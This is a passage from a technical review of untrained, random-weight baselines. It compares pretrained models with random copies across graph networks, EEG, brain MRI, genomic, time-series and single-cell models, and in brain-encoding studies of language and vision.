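GraphCL led at every dataset size with the smallest and largest trees. With medium trees, the controls did better than GraphCL at 600 graphs but worse at larger sizes. The crossover therefore depends on the task as well as on the number of graphs. GraphCL and the untrained encoder improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of graphs, while the handcrafted statistics soon stopped improving. All the nodes in these graphs had the same input features, which probably weakened the untrained encoder.

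Some papers still report an untrained baseline. *FastGCL* (2022) ran untrained versions of four GNN architectures to measure how much neighbourhood aggregation contributes by itself. In *STARS* (2026), which represents human–robot interaction as graphs, the random encoder did noticeably worse than the pretrained one on most F1 scores.

### When handcrafted statistics are the stronger baseline

A large improvement over an untrained network can hide a small practical gain, as in the study of antibiotic activity. On REDDIT-BINARY, GraphCL scores 89.5%, which is 12.7 points above the untrained GIN but only 1.8 points above the seven handcrafted numbers. The untrained GIN seems to be a weak baseline on this dataset, so comparing GraphCL with it greatly overstates the usefulness of contrastive training.

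Handcrafted statistics do best when the label is related to a graph's size or density. On PROTEINS, the number of nodes alone gives 71.8% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for random numbers and 75.4% for the best contrastive method. Khanna and colleagues cite earlier work that found strong correlations of this kind in the same collection of datasets.

Statistics also have an advantage when nodes have no features, as in the three social datasets, because a GNN then has only the edges as input. An untrained GIN with sum pooling can encode the number of nodes and edges, but a linear classifier may not easily recover the distribution of neighbours from its random units. The GIN's outputs also grow with the size of the graph, whereas Khanna and colleagues rescaled the statistics before fitting the classifier. Width may matter too, since Böker and colleagues' untrained GIN, with 512 units per layer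 and averaged outputs, reached 82.3% on REDDIT-BINARY. They used a different protocol, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

The order reverses when labels depend on node features or on patterns that simple counts miss. The untrained GIN beats the statistics on all four molecular and protein datasets in the table, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Statistics that include atom types would be a stronger baseline on these datasets.

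### Why some random weights fail

Bui, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Random Weights in Graph Neural Networks*, tried to replace trained message-passing weights with random ones. In their method, RAP-GNN, an input layer, trained on the task's labels and then frozen, turns each node's features into a vector. Random layers then mix the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and a trained classifier makes the prediction.

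RAP-GNN's random layers use diagonal matrices, which multiply each number in a node's vector by its own random factor between 0 and 1 without mixing the numbers. RAP-GNN draws new factors every time it processes the data. Bui and colleagues compared this method with full random matrices, which do mix the numbers, and with matrices drawn only once. The first two columns below give accuracy on a large network of products, with two architectures. The last two give ROC-AUC on a large protein network and on a set of 1,513 molecules.

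| Message-passing layers | Products, GCN | Products, GraphSAGE | Proteins | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained input layer only) | 72.8 | 74.7 | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| Trained with the whole network | 75.9 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 73.0 |
| Full random, drawn once | 27.7 | 27.0 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| Full random, redrawn | 26.1 | 26.9 | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Diagonal random, drawn once | 74.9 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
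| Diagonal random, redrawn (RAP-GNN) | 75.6 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 73.4 |

On the product network, adding full random layers reduced accuracy by about 45 points from what the input layer alone achieved, while adding diagonal random layers increased it to nearly the level of full training. RAP-GNN also trained up to six times faster and used about a third of the memory.

Bui and colleagues attribute the failure to the average entry of the random matrix. If the entries lie between 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, so each output is roughly half the sum of all the inputs. The outputs for a given node are then nearly identical, and nodes differ from one another by little more than a single number. A diagonal matrix avoids this by keeping the inputs separate.

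A random matrix almost always keeps every direction, so their conclusion that the expected rank (the number of independent directions in the node vectors) falls to 1 is too strong. The shared direction does become much stronger than the others, though. With 256 inputs, the average part of the matrix stretches the shared direction by a factor of about 128, while the random part stretches any other direction by at most about 9. After three layers, the shared direction is a few thousand times stronger.

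Standard initialization draws weights centred on zero, so they have no such shared direction. The poor scores of full random matrices are therefore weak evidence against ordinary untrained GNNs, such as the one that did well in *Deep Graph Infomax*. But they show that a random-weight control can fail because of how its weights are drawn. A researcher who used all-positive weights as a control on the product network would report a training increment of almost 50 points.

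RAP-GNN's score is not an untrained baseline either, because its input layer was trained on the labels. On the product network with a GCN, that layer alone reaches 72.8%, and the random layers add only 2.8 points. Bui and colleagues came closer to an untrained network when they replaced the trained input layer with a fixed random one and tested it on three citation networks. This version reached 82.8% on Cora (81.5% with full training), 71.5% on Citeseer (70.9%) and 78.8% on Pubmed (79.0%). On these small datasets, training the GNN layers seems to add almost nothing.

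When they also redrew the input layer, accuracy on Cora fell to 26.3%. The classifier then received each node in different coordinates every time, so it could not learn a stable rule.

### Random node features and untrained tickets

Random node features serve a different purpose from random weights. They are random numbers attached to the nodes as input, and the GNN that receives them is normally trained. They make otherwise identical nodes distinguishable, which helps the GNN tell apart graphs that the WL test cannot.

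Giving each node a random number can help a network tell the six-node ring from the two triangles. A message that travels along three edges can return to its starting node in a triangle but not in the ring. If all the nodes are identical, the returning message looks the same as any other, but with random numbers the network can learn to detect a node's own number coming back.

In *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization* (2020), Abboud and colleagues tested this on datasets designed to require more expressive power than the WL test has. GNNs with random node features came close to the accuracy of more complex architectures that pass messages between groups of nodes. They took longer to train, but randomizing only some of the features sped up training and improved accuracy. Bui and colleagues list work by Sato and colleagues (2021) among studies that use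 random features to strengthen GNNs.

A control for a model that uses random node features should keep those features and randomize only the weights. Removing the features as well would mix the effect of training with the effect of being able to tell nodes apart. The untrained GCN on the karate club already combines random weights with random features, because its first layer turns each member's unique label into a random vector.

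"Untrained tickets" are trained despite their name. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *You Can Have Better Graph Neural Networks by Not Training Weights*, start with a GNN whose weights θ are random and never change. They search for a mask *m*, a list of zeros and ones that switches each weight off or on, by solving

minimize over *m*: loss[GNN with weights θ × *m*, labels]

Every weight has a score, and gradient descent adjusts the scores to reduce the loss on the labels. The method removes the weights with the lowest scores, gradually increasing the share it removes to as much as 99%. Huang and colleagues repeat the phrase "masking is training" from earlier work, which is accurate because a network with a million random weights has 2^1,000,000 possible masks, and the labels determine which one the method selects.

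The tickets did best against very deep GCNs, whose node vectors tend to become indistinguishable. With 32 layers, the ticket reached 77.5% on Cora, compared with 21.2% for an ordinary trained GCN and 75.5% for a trained GCN with shortcut connections. However, the two-layer trained GCN in the *Deep Graph Infomax* comparison reached 81.5%. The result shows that masking can avoid a problem with training deep GNNs, but it isn't evidence that training is unnecessary.

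| Method | What is random | What learns from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight control | All the encoder's weights | Only the probe |
| RAP-GNN | The message-passing weights | The input layer and the classifier |
| Random node features | Part or all of the input | Usually the whole network |
| Untrained ticket | The values of the weights | Which weights the network uses |

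## Untrained copies of EEG, brain-scan, genomic and time-series models

Developers in many sciences now release foundation models, which are large networks trained once on broad data for reuse on many tasks. Several recent audits have compared released models with copies that have random weights. Some audits freeze both networks and fit a probe. Others fine-tune both in full, which makes the random copy a baseline trained from scratch.

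### Frozen EEG models

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested five released EEG models and one of their own. They started the project because their own model classified imagined movements poorly. A linear probe on its output had an AUC of 0.507, barely above chance, while a probe on band power reached 0.741. Band power is the strength of the signal in each of five frequency ranges at each electrode.

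Jeon and colleagues therefore compared every model with a band-power baseline and an untrained copy. They also chose the layer using validation data and reported that layer's test score, because the best test score across many layers may be high by chance. On three benchmarks, choosing the layer on test data would have raised the best layer's score by 0.034 on average. In 9 of 36 cases, it would have made a middle layer look better than the output layer, even though the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer.

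The table gives the frozen results on four tasks as pretrained / untrained, averaged over three seeds. P300, the study's example of an event-related potential, is a brain response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus a person is watching for.

| Model | P300 (AUC) | Sleep stage (balanced accuracy) | Emotion (macro-F1) | Imagined movement (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.768 / 0.703 | 0.596 / 0.461 | 0.165 / 0.139 | 0.344 / 0.288 |
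| LaBraM | 0.742 / 0.684 | 0.527 / 0.479 | 0.168 / 0.136 | 0.354 / 0.301 |
| EEGPT | 0.588 / 0.641 | 0.552 / 0.584 | 0.151 / 0.154 | 0.278 / 0.379 |
| LUNA | 0.615 / 0.568 | 0.568 / 0.593 | 0.165 / 0.174 | 0.316 / 0.344 |
| LuMamba | 0.628 / 0.581 | 0.565 / 0.601 | 0.162 / 0.167 | not run |
| Jeon and colleagues' own | 0.795 / 0.763 | 0.366 / 0.360 | 0.147 / 0.142 | 0.370 / 0.365 |
| Band power (rounded) | about 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.19 | about 0.515 |

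The untrained copy matched or beat the pretrained network for three of six models on sleep, three of six on emotion, two of five on imagined movement and one of six on P300. EEGPT, LUNA and LuMamba fell behind their untrained copies on both sleep and emotion, while CBraMod and LaBraM beat theirs on all four tasks. The value of pretraining therefore seems to depend on the model at least as much as on the task.

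The emotion results are weak evidence either way. The three untrained copies beat their pretrained versions by only 0.003 to 0.008, and no encoder scores above 0.174, while a band-power probe fitted to shuffled labels scores about 0.12. The sleep results are more informative because every network scores well above the chance level of 0.2. The three untrained copies lead there by 0.024 to 0.035. On other tasks, two draws of the same untrained network differed by 0.030 on average, so these leads don't show that pretraining did harm. But they mean that a sleep score of 0.55 to 0.57 from these models is no evidence that pretraining helped.

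Band power beat every model on emotion and imagined movement. EEGNet, a small convolutional network trained from scratch, reached 0.552 on imagined movement, so those data do contain a usable signal. On sleep, five pretrained models beat band power, and without the untrained copies, all five results would have looked like evidence that pretraining helped.

Jeon and colleagues' own model shows how much the architecture can matter. A programming error made its 64 input filters, designed to cover 2 to 100 Hz, pass only frequencies below 1 Hz. This removes most of the input except slow signals such as P300. On P300, the model has the best score in the table, and its untrained copy beats four of the five released models. On the imagined-movement benchmark that prompted the project, an early layer scored 0.2 higher than the output, and the untrained copy had almost the same peak, so the peak came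 from the architecture.

### Gains after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can use information that a linear probe cannot, so Jeon and colleagues also trained all the weights of the pretrained and random networks on five benchmarks. The pretrained network had the higher mean score in 23 of 30 comparisons, but only five of these gains, and one loss, exceeded twice the standard deviation across five runs.

That threshold is strict, because with five runs it is about four standard errors of the mean. An ordinary 95% interval excludes zero for seven gains and two losses. Most of the other gains are still too uncertain to count as evidence for pretraining, and a single run can be badly misleading. LaBraM's result on one benchmark was −0.060 in one run but averaged +0.059 over five.

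Three of the five clear gains belong to released models, and two of these are on TUAB, a set of normal and abnormal recordings from a hospital archive that most of the models used in pretraining. The third and most impressive is on the imagined-movement benchmark Lee2019, where pretraining raised CBraMod's AUC by 0.237, to 0.848, with fine-tuning, but by only about 0.016 with frozen weights. Here a linear probe greatly understated how good a starting point the pretrained weights were for further training.

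The practical gain from pretraining CBraMod is smaller than 0.237. CBraMod reached only about 0.61 from random weights, but EEGNet, a small network that needed no pretraining, reached 0.796 on the same data. Pretrained CBraMod therefore scored about 0.05 higher than EEGNet.

LUNA showed the opposite pattern on APAVA, a dataset for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Its pretrained and untrained networks did about equally well when frozen, but after fine-tuning the pretrained one was 0.290 worse. Jeon and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the learning rates, which they had set ten times lower for pretrained networks. With equal rates, the pretrained network was still 0.124 to 0.287 worse. But the test set contains only four people, so the result may not hold for others.

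### Clinical EEG

In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested five frozen EEG models on clinical tasks and ran untrained copies of two of them, REVE and BIOT. REVE has 69 million weights and was trained on more than 60,000 hours of recordings. BIOT is about a twentieth of the size. The table gives AUC, and its last column shows the best handcrafted baseline for each task, sometimes with a different classifier.

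| Model and task | Pretrained | Untrained | Handcrafted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVE: seizure or not | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.739 |
| REVE: Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.671 |
| REVE: normal, mild impairment or dementia | 0.570 | 0.667 | 0.736 |
| BIOT: Alzheimer's or healthy | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| BIOT: Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.687 | 0.633 | 0.671 |

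Pretrained REVE beat its untrained copy by 10 points on seizures and 19 points on distinguishing two dementias, but the untrained copy was 10 points better on the third task. Each of these comparisons used three draws of random weights. Pretraining did not improve BIOT's results on Alzheimer's disease. It improved them by 5 points on the other task, but that comparison used only one draw, and the 95% interval runs from −2.9 to 15.1 points.

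The seizure task also shows roughly where REVE's score came from. A linear probe on a random projection of the raw signal was at chance, with an AUC of 0.505. The untrained REVE reached 0.691, about the same as a linear probe on simple handcrafted features, and pretraining added the rest. REVE's architecture probably makes simple properties of the waveform available without training.

Zare is cautious about REVE's gains because Zare also required a model to beat handcrafted features by a margin whose interval excludes zero. REVE led the best handcrafted baseline by 5.4 points on seizures (interval −0.4 to 11.2, from only 23 patients) and by 9.6 points on the two dementias (interval −3.2 to 23.4). The data therefore support a contribution from REVE's pretraining on these two tasks, but leave open whether a clinic would do better with REVE than with simpler features.

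### Mismatched inputs and small probes

A developer could object that an audit gave the model inputs in the wrong format. This would hurt the performance of the pretrained network more than that of the untrained one, which was never trained on a particular format. The two EEG audits list several such mismatches, and their results only partly address the objection.

Jeon and colleagues gave CBraMod 5-second windows instead of the 30-second windows it was trained on, and it still beat its untrained copy on all four tasks in the table. LUNA and LuMamba received the sampling rate and window length they were trained on, yet they lost to their untrained copies on sleep and emotion. Mismatches in sampling rate and window length are therefore poor explanations for the ties. A mismatch in channel format is harder to rule out, because LUNA was pretrained on standardized voltage differences between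 pairs of electrodes, whereas Jeon and colleagues measured each electrode against the average of all electrodes.

REVE requires the position of each electrode as input. In Zare's seizure data, 12 of the 18 channels had positions that matched neither of the two electrodes they came from. The pretrained network still beat its untrained copy by 10 points, and correct positions might have increased its lead.

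The case where REVE's random weights did better has a more serious problem. Zare standardized the recordings for the other tasks in the table, but the frozen REVE received those for this task in volts. EEG voltages are usually tens of millionths of a volt, so the inputs were thousands of times smaller than in the other tasks. The constants that a trained network adds at each layer could swamp inputs that small, while in a random network those constants often start at zero. Repeating the comparison on standardized recordings would test this explanation. Without that test, the result is weak evidence that REVE's pretraining hurts on new patients.

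The frozen features' weak results are probably not due to the linear probe being too simple to find what the models have learned. Jeon and colleagues tried a probe with a hidden layer on the pretrained encoders' outputs, and it beat the linear probe by more than three points in at most one of 18 cases. For two models, they also tried a trainable readout that weights different parts of the recording, and it did worse than simple averaging in all six tests. However, CBraMod's large gain after fine-tuning shows that frozen probes of any kind can miss some of the value of pretraining.

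Reducing the labelled data didn't separate the pretrained and untrained networks either. In the studies of sentence encoders, trained networks did better than untrained ones when the probe had few examples. When Jeon and colleagues cut the labels to 10%, the difference in scores shifted in the pretrained network's favour by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 cases. In three of those five, the pretrained network still scored lower than the untrained one.

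### Scanning sites in brain MRI

Zare found that a linear probe could identify with perfect accuracy which of two datasets an EEG recording came from, with each of the five pretrained encoders. This could suggest that the models had learned the quirks of each hospital's equipment. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) used an untrained network to test the equivalent claim for brain MRI.

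Rahbar compared three frozen copies of SwinUNETR, a network for 3D medical images. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, one was pretrained on CT scans, and one had random weights. Linear probes predicted which of six sites had scanned each of 546 people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes on the last layer scored 0.948 with brain pretraining, 0.926 with CT pretraining and 0.956 with random weights. On a second set of people from six other sites, the scores were 0.87, 0.79 and 0.88.

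Untrained networks can identify the site because the scans' brightness values already differ between sites. Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 points and fitted a probe directly to these values, which gave a site score of 0.95. A scanner's settings affect the brightness and contrast of the whole image, and random filters preserve such coarse differences. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed the site scores, so differences between the sites' participants are unlikely to be the main cause, although unrecorded differences could contribute.

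Because the site signal is already in the input, a researcher has to remove it deliberately. More varied training scans might have prevented it if pretraining had created it. Removing the signal can also harm the network's performance. When Rahbar removed the directions that predicted site from every stage of a network for outlining brain structures, the overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left the overlap at 0.83, so the directions that predicted site also carried information about anatomy.

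Rahbar then tested whether pretraining helped to predict age, sex or autism diagnosis. A pretrained network led by at least 0.05 in one of 30 comparisons, and the untrained network led by that much in nine. This is weaker evidence than the site result because all the networks predicted these properties poorly, so the test might have missed a real benefit. The result also depended heavily on how the data were divided. A single split showed five apparent gains from pretraining, but the average of 50 splits showed only one.

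An additional experiment on functional MRI, which tracks brain activity over time, shows why a raw-input baseline is also necessary. A linear probe on the raw input, the correlations between activity in different brain regions, predicted age with an *R*² of 0.507. After one layer of random weights, the *R*² fell to about 0.05. A trained network with an *R*² of 0.3 would far outperform this untrained one but still do worse than the raw input. Rahbar's random network was a plain stack of layers, not a copy of a published model, and its first layer reduced nearly 20,000 correlations to 768 numbers, which may account for much of the drop.

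### Time-series models

EEG is one kind of time series, and developers have also built foundation models for time series in general, from accelerometer readings to spoken digits. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) tested seven of these models on up to 27 classification datasets. They froze each model and five untrained copies of it, fitted four kinds of classifier on each, and averaged the results. Accuracy and mean gain are in percentage points.

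| Model | Pretrained | Untrained | Mean gain | Datasets won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT-Small | 70.3 | 68.0 | 2.3 | 21 / 1 / 4 |
| MOMENT-Base | 69.8 | 68.4 | 1.4 | 17 / 0 / 9 |
| MOMENT-Large | 70.2 | 68.4 | 1.8 | 16 / 0 / 10 |
| Mantis | 72.8 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 18 / 1 / 7 |
| MantisV2 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 2.6 | 16 / 0 / 10 |
| UniTS | 65.1 | 62.8 | 2.2 | 18 / 1 / 8 |
| NuTime | 62.6 | 57.4 | 5.2 | 21 / 0 / 5 |

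Pretraining raised the mean accuracy of every model, by 2.6 points on average. After a correction for testing seven models, only NuTime's gain was statistically significant, but the other six may also have benefited. MOMENT-Small, for example, beat its untrained copies on 21 datasets and lost on four. Two of those losses were around 20 points, and with 26 datasets, a few large losses can keep a fairly consistent advantage from reaching significance. The gain was significant across all 183 pairs of model and dataset, although the pairs are not independent because the same datasets recur for each model.

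The small gains don't seem to be due to weak probes. The average gain was 2.3 points with linear classifiers and 2.8 with nonlinear ones. The Mantis models, however, gained about 4 points with nonlinear classifiers and only 1 or 1.5 with linear ones, so a linear probe alone would have underrated them. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim did not fine-tune the models and do not extend their conclusions to fine-tuning.

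ROCKET, which passes a time series through fixed random filters designed for such data, outperformed all the models that had large-scale pretraining. On the 24 datasets that every method completed, it scored 75.4%, against 73.1% for Mantis. The comparison somewhat favours ROCKET, because each foundation model's score is an average over four classifiers, some less suitable than others.

Some time-series forecasters contain a language model pretrained on text. Tan, Merrill and colleagues examined them in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024). According to Jeon and colleagues, they found that the language model could be removed without loss. Removing the language model is a different test from randomizing its weights, because it also changes the architecture. If the forecasts are just as good without the language model, neither its pretraining nor its architecture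 was necessary for that task. This result is little evidence about foundation models trained on time series themselves.

### Genomes and cells

Many genomic foundation models treat DNA as text and learn to predict hidden parts of a sequence. *Genomic Foundationless Models* compared seven of them with randomly initialized counterparts on 52 tasks and found that pretraining brought only modest improvements. The paper's main result doesn't separate frozen copies from fine-tuned ones, so it is hard to compare with the EEG probes.

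The results depended strongly on the tokenizer, the rule that divides a sequence into the pieces a model reads. Models that read single letters often matched or beat larger pretrained models that read longer pieces, while models with subword tokenizers appeared to gain more from pretraining. An untrained copy must therefore use the same tokenizer as the pretrained model it is compared with. The study also found that the pretrained models had limited sensitivity to mutations of known clinical importance, which high scores on ordinary classification tasks could easily hide.

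*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) proposes that the gains are small because a missing piece of DNA is much harder to predict from its surroundings than a missing word, which the rest of the sentence often narrows down to a few candidates. According to the paper, models therefore fail to learn confident predictions, disagree with one another and make little use of relationships between different parts of the sequence.

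Predicting DNA can still teach a network something useful. Mupparapu, Krishnamurthy and Puduppully (2025), in *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining*, trained models first on a task's own sequences without labels, then on the labels. These models matched or outperformed models trained from scratch with the same amount of compute. Mupparapu and colleagues add that pretraining on the whole genome may still give higher scores.

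Two audits of single-cell models, which learn from gene activity in individual cells, show that the conclusion can change with the model and the test. *Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models* used frozen networks to predict which of four age groups a cell's donor belonged to. Balanced accuracy (chance is 0.25) was 0.344 for the pretrained Geneformer and 0.236 for a copy with random weights. For layer 9 of another model, scGPT, it was 0.276 with pretrained weights and 0.278 with random ones.

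Geneformer's gain is good evidence that pretraining made age easier to decode, though the comparison used only one set of random weights. scGPT's result of 0.276 is so close to chance that there is hardly any age signal to explain, although the paper attributes it to the model's architecture and input. The tie between trained and untrained scGPT mainly shows that the probe couldn't decode age from that layer.

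scGPT also gained nothing from pretraining when researchers fine-tuned it to predict how switching genes on or off changes a cell's gene activity. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, the pretrained network and one that started from random weights had almost identical scores. The mean difference was 0.004 over three datasets, with ten separately trained from-scratch networks per dataset. This result concerns scGPT's weights as a starting point, not its frozen representation.

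*Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) found that pretraining improved image networks trained to classify unstained cells. A vision transformer reached 90.5% accuracy from pretrained weights and 87.8% from random ones, even though the from-scratch network trained for longer. A small pretrained convolutional network (90.0%) also beat a much larger one trained from scratch (88.0%). Transformer accuracy varied by about half a point or less between runs, so the gain is unlikely to be noise.

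## Untrained networks as predictors of brain activity

In the EEG and MRI audits, networks took brain recordings as input. Neuroscientists also use networks as models of the brain. They give the same sentences or pictures to a person and to a network, then test how well the network's activations predict the person's brain activity.

### Encoding models and noise ceilings

The usual tool is an encoding model, a regression from a network's activations to recorded brain responses. Suppose the network turns stimulus *x*ᵢ into the vector *h*(*x*ᵢ), and a scanner records the response *y*ᵢ in one voxel. Ridge regression, the most common choice, finds the weights *w* that minimize

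Σ [*y*ᵢ − *w*·*h*(*x*ᵢ)]² + λ‖*w*‖²

where the second term penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. Researchers fit separate weights for each voxel, electrode or neuron and predict the responses to held-out stimuli. The score is the correlation *r* between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over recording sites. An encoding model is therefore a probe whose label is a brain response.

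Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. Many studies therefore divide a network's score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score the data allow. Some studies estimate the ceiling by predicting one person's responses from other people's. If a network scores 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.4, the normalized score is 0.5. Dividing by a low ceiling can make a weak correlation look impressive, but it doesn't change the ratio between a trained and an untrained network's scores.

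Researchers often take a high score as evidence that the network represents language or the visual world much as the brain does. If they also claim that the network learned to do so, the natural control is to run the same regression on an untrained copy, as with any other probe.

### Language models

In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues compared language models with brain recordings from people reading and listening. Some transformers predicted most of the variation allowed by the noise ceiling, and untrained copies scored about half as well as trained ones. A random embedding with as many features as GPT-2 XL did not predict reliably, so the number of features alone could not explain the untrained scores. They suggested that the architecture produces partly brain-like representations even before training, much as evolution might prepare a brain for learning.

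Pasquiou and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, tested how well language models fit fMRI recordings of people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. The fit of untrained models differed significantly by architecture, with recurrent networks scoring highest. Training consistently improved the fit in a network of brain regions.

In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (2024), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues looked for the parts of a transformer responsible for the untrained score. From each model they selected the 4,096 units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with strings of non-words, the same comparison neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language regions. They then built up a single untrained transformer block one component at a time.

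The last token's vector alone predicted almost none of the brain activity. Using attention to mix in the other tokens improved prediction sharply, and averaging all the tokens did nearly as well. Adding attention heads helped, as did passing the result through the same random weights a second time, but adding information about word order did not. The final model, SUMA, is little more than attention with random weights, applied repeatedly.

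The table compares SUMA with trained and untrained versions of six language models (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama-2). Scores are raw correlations, and the table gives the lowest and highest among the six models. Each untrained score is an average over five draws.

| Dataset | Six trained models | The same six, untrained | SUMA (untrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 0.32 to 0.41 | 0.15 to 0.32 | 0.43 |
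| Story, heard | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Sentences, word by word | 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Separate sentences | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Story, read | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Average of the five | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.24 | 0.32 |

SUMA has the highest average score, but only its weights are untrained. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose its design using the first three datasets, so its scores on those are somewhat inflated. On the two datasets they held back, SUMA beat every trained model on the story but lost to all of them on the separate sentences.

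Those separate sentences are the most informative test because a sentence's place in a longer text could not help with prediction. All six trained models scored between 0.29 and 0.37 on them, and no untrained model scored above 0.23. On the story that people heard, SUMA reached 0.44, while no trained model exceeded 0.10. SUMA's random attention is unlikely to capture a story's meaning better than a trained language model, but it could easily track how much text had gone by.

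### Sentence position, length and leaky splits

Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that on the dataset of short passages, untrained language models predicted no brain activity beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage could predict. Those two features, together with fixed word embeddings, also explained most of the trained models' scores.

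An untrained network can encode the length of a text without having learned any language. Suppose every text starts with the same marker token. In an average over *n* tokens, the marker has a weight of 1/*n*, so a linear readout can recover a rough estimate of *n*. If the network also receives the earlier sentences of the passage, *n* grows with each sentence, so it also indicates the sentence's position. This may be why averaging worked so well in the experiments that led to SUMA, although AlKhamissi and colleagues did not explain it this way.

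Splitting the data at random can make the problem worse. The blood flow that fMRI measures changes over several seconds, so neighbouring measurements resemble each other. With a random split, the fitting set often contains the immediate neighbours of a test sentence, and a regression can use any feature that changes slowly over time to predict the response to the test sentence. Holding out whole passages or stories largely prevents this.

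Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues examined three widely used datasets in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, a 2025 preprint that appeared in 2026 as *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They found that random train-test splits had contributed to influential but spurious findings. Position and word rate (how many words a person receives per measurement) predicted brain activity about as well as trained language models did, and fully accounted for the scores of untrained ones. How researchers extract activations could also favour one class of model over another. In a review of the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase notes that random splits affected two core results of the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues.

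AlKhamissi and colleagues had tested the objection before that preprint appeared. They repeated Feghhi and colleagues' control on the passages and found that sentence length and position predicted only a small part of what their models predicted. They also replaced the text with the same tokens in a random order, then with an unrelated sentence of the same length. Alignment fell on some datasets, so length was not the only thing the regression used. However, they had chosen linear regression as their main metric because it was the only one that behaved as expected under these controls, so the controls are not independent support for it.

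The two sides disagree about how much simple features explain, and both have a stake in the answer. Schrimpf is an author of the SUMA paper, and Feghhi is an author of both critiques. The critics have the stronger case on untrained models because their account also explains why these models did relatively badly on separate sentences. Their case doesn't show that training adds nothing in language.

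*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) tested 12 language, vision and combined models on recordings from 498 electrodes inside the brain that passed a reliability filter. Every trained model predicted neural activity better than its random copy, both on average and at almost every electrode. The paper concludes that experience is necessary for predicting neural activity, but the lower scores of the random copies show only that experience helps.

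### Early and late visual cortex

The visual system works in stages. The first cortical area, V1, responds mainly to edges and simple patterns, while inferior temporal (IT) cortex, near the end of the sequence, responds to whole objects. Random filters can detect simple patterns, as the theory of convolution and pooling explains, so an untrained network should predict activity in V1 better than in IT.

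Several studies of V1 use representational similarity analysis instead of regression. For every pair of images, they measure how different the network's two responses are, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. This method fits no weights to the brain data, so it has less freedom to pick out a few useful features.

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained convolutional network matched human V1 better than one trained by backpropagation, the standard training method, but its correlation was only 0.053. In two checks of the untrained network's calibration, it led by 0.041 and 0.033, and was ahead in all five runs each time. The trained network had learned from the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, but the comparison used much larger images. This mismatch could hurt learned filters more than random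 ones.

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) tracked how the alignment between initially untrained networks and brain activity changed during training. Backpropagation removed 90% of the alignment with V1 in a single pass through the training images, while two learning rules closer to biology kept about 70%. Alignment with an area that responds to objects tended to rise during training, most with backpropagation, but this trend was weaker than the drop in V1. Training on object labels may therefore replace general-purpose filters with features that matter for recognition.

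Other results from early visual areas favour trained networks. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) fitted a network's second layer to recordings from V2, the next area after V1. Random weights in the first two layers gave a worse fit than trained weights, and adding more random layers did not help. Keeping the trained first layer and randomizing only the second gave a much better fit than randomizing both. Predicting V2 activity may already require features that random filters rarely provide, though the methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the V1 results.

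Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison for IT in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and extracted the responses of each model's second-to-last layer. For each model, they reduced the similarities between images to 50 dimensions, then measured how often each dimension reappeared in other models, which they call its universality. They then used the 50 dimensions to predict activity at 298 recording sites in the IT cortex of two macaques.

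The average correlation was 0.355 for the main set of models and 0.162, or 46% of the trained score, for untrained copies of their 79 distinct architectures. Squaring the correlations gives the approximate share of variance explained, which was about 13% for the trained models and 3% for the untrained copies, or about a fifth of the trained level. Dividing by the noise ceilings, which had medians of 0.71 and 0.83 in the two animals, would leave these ratios almost unchanged.

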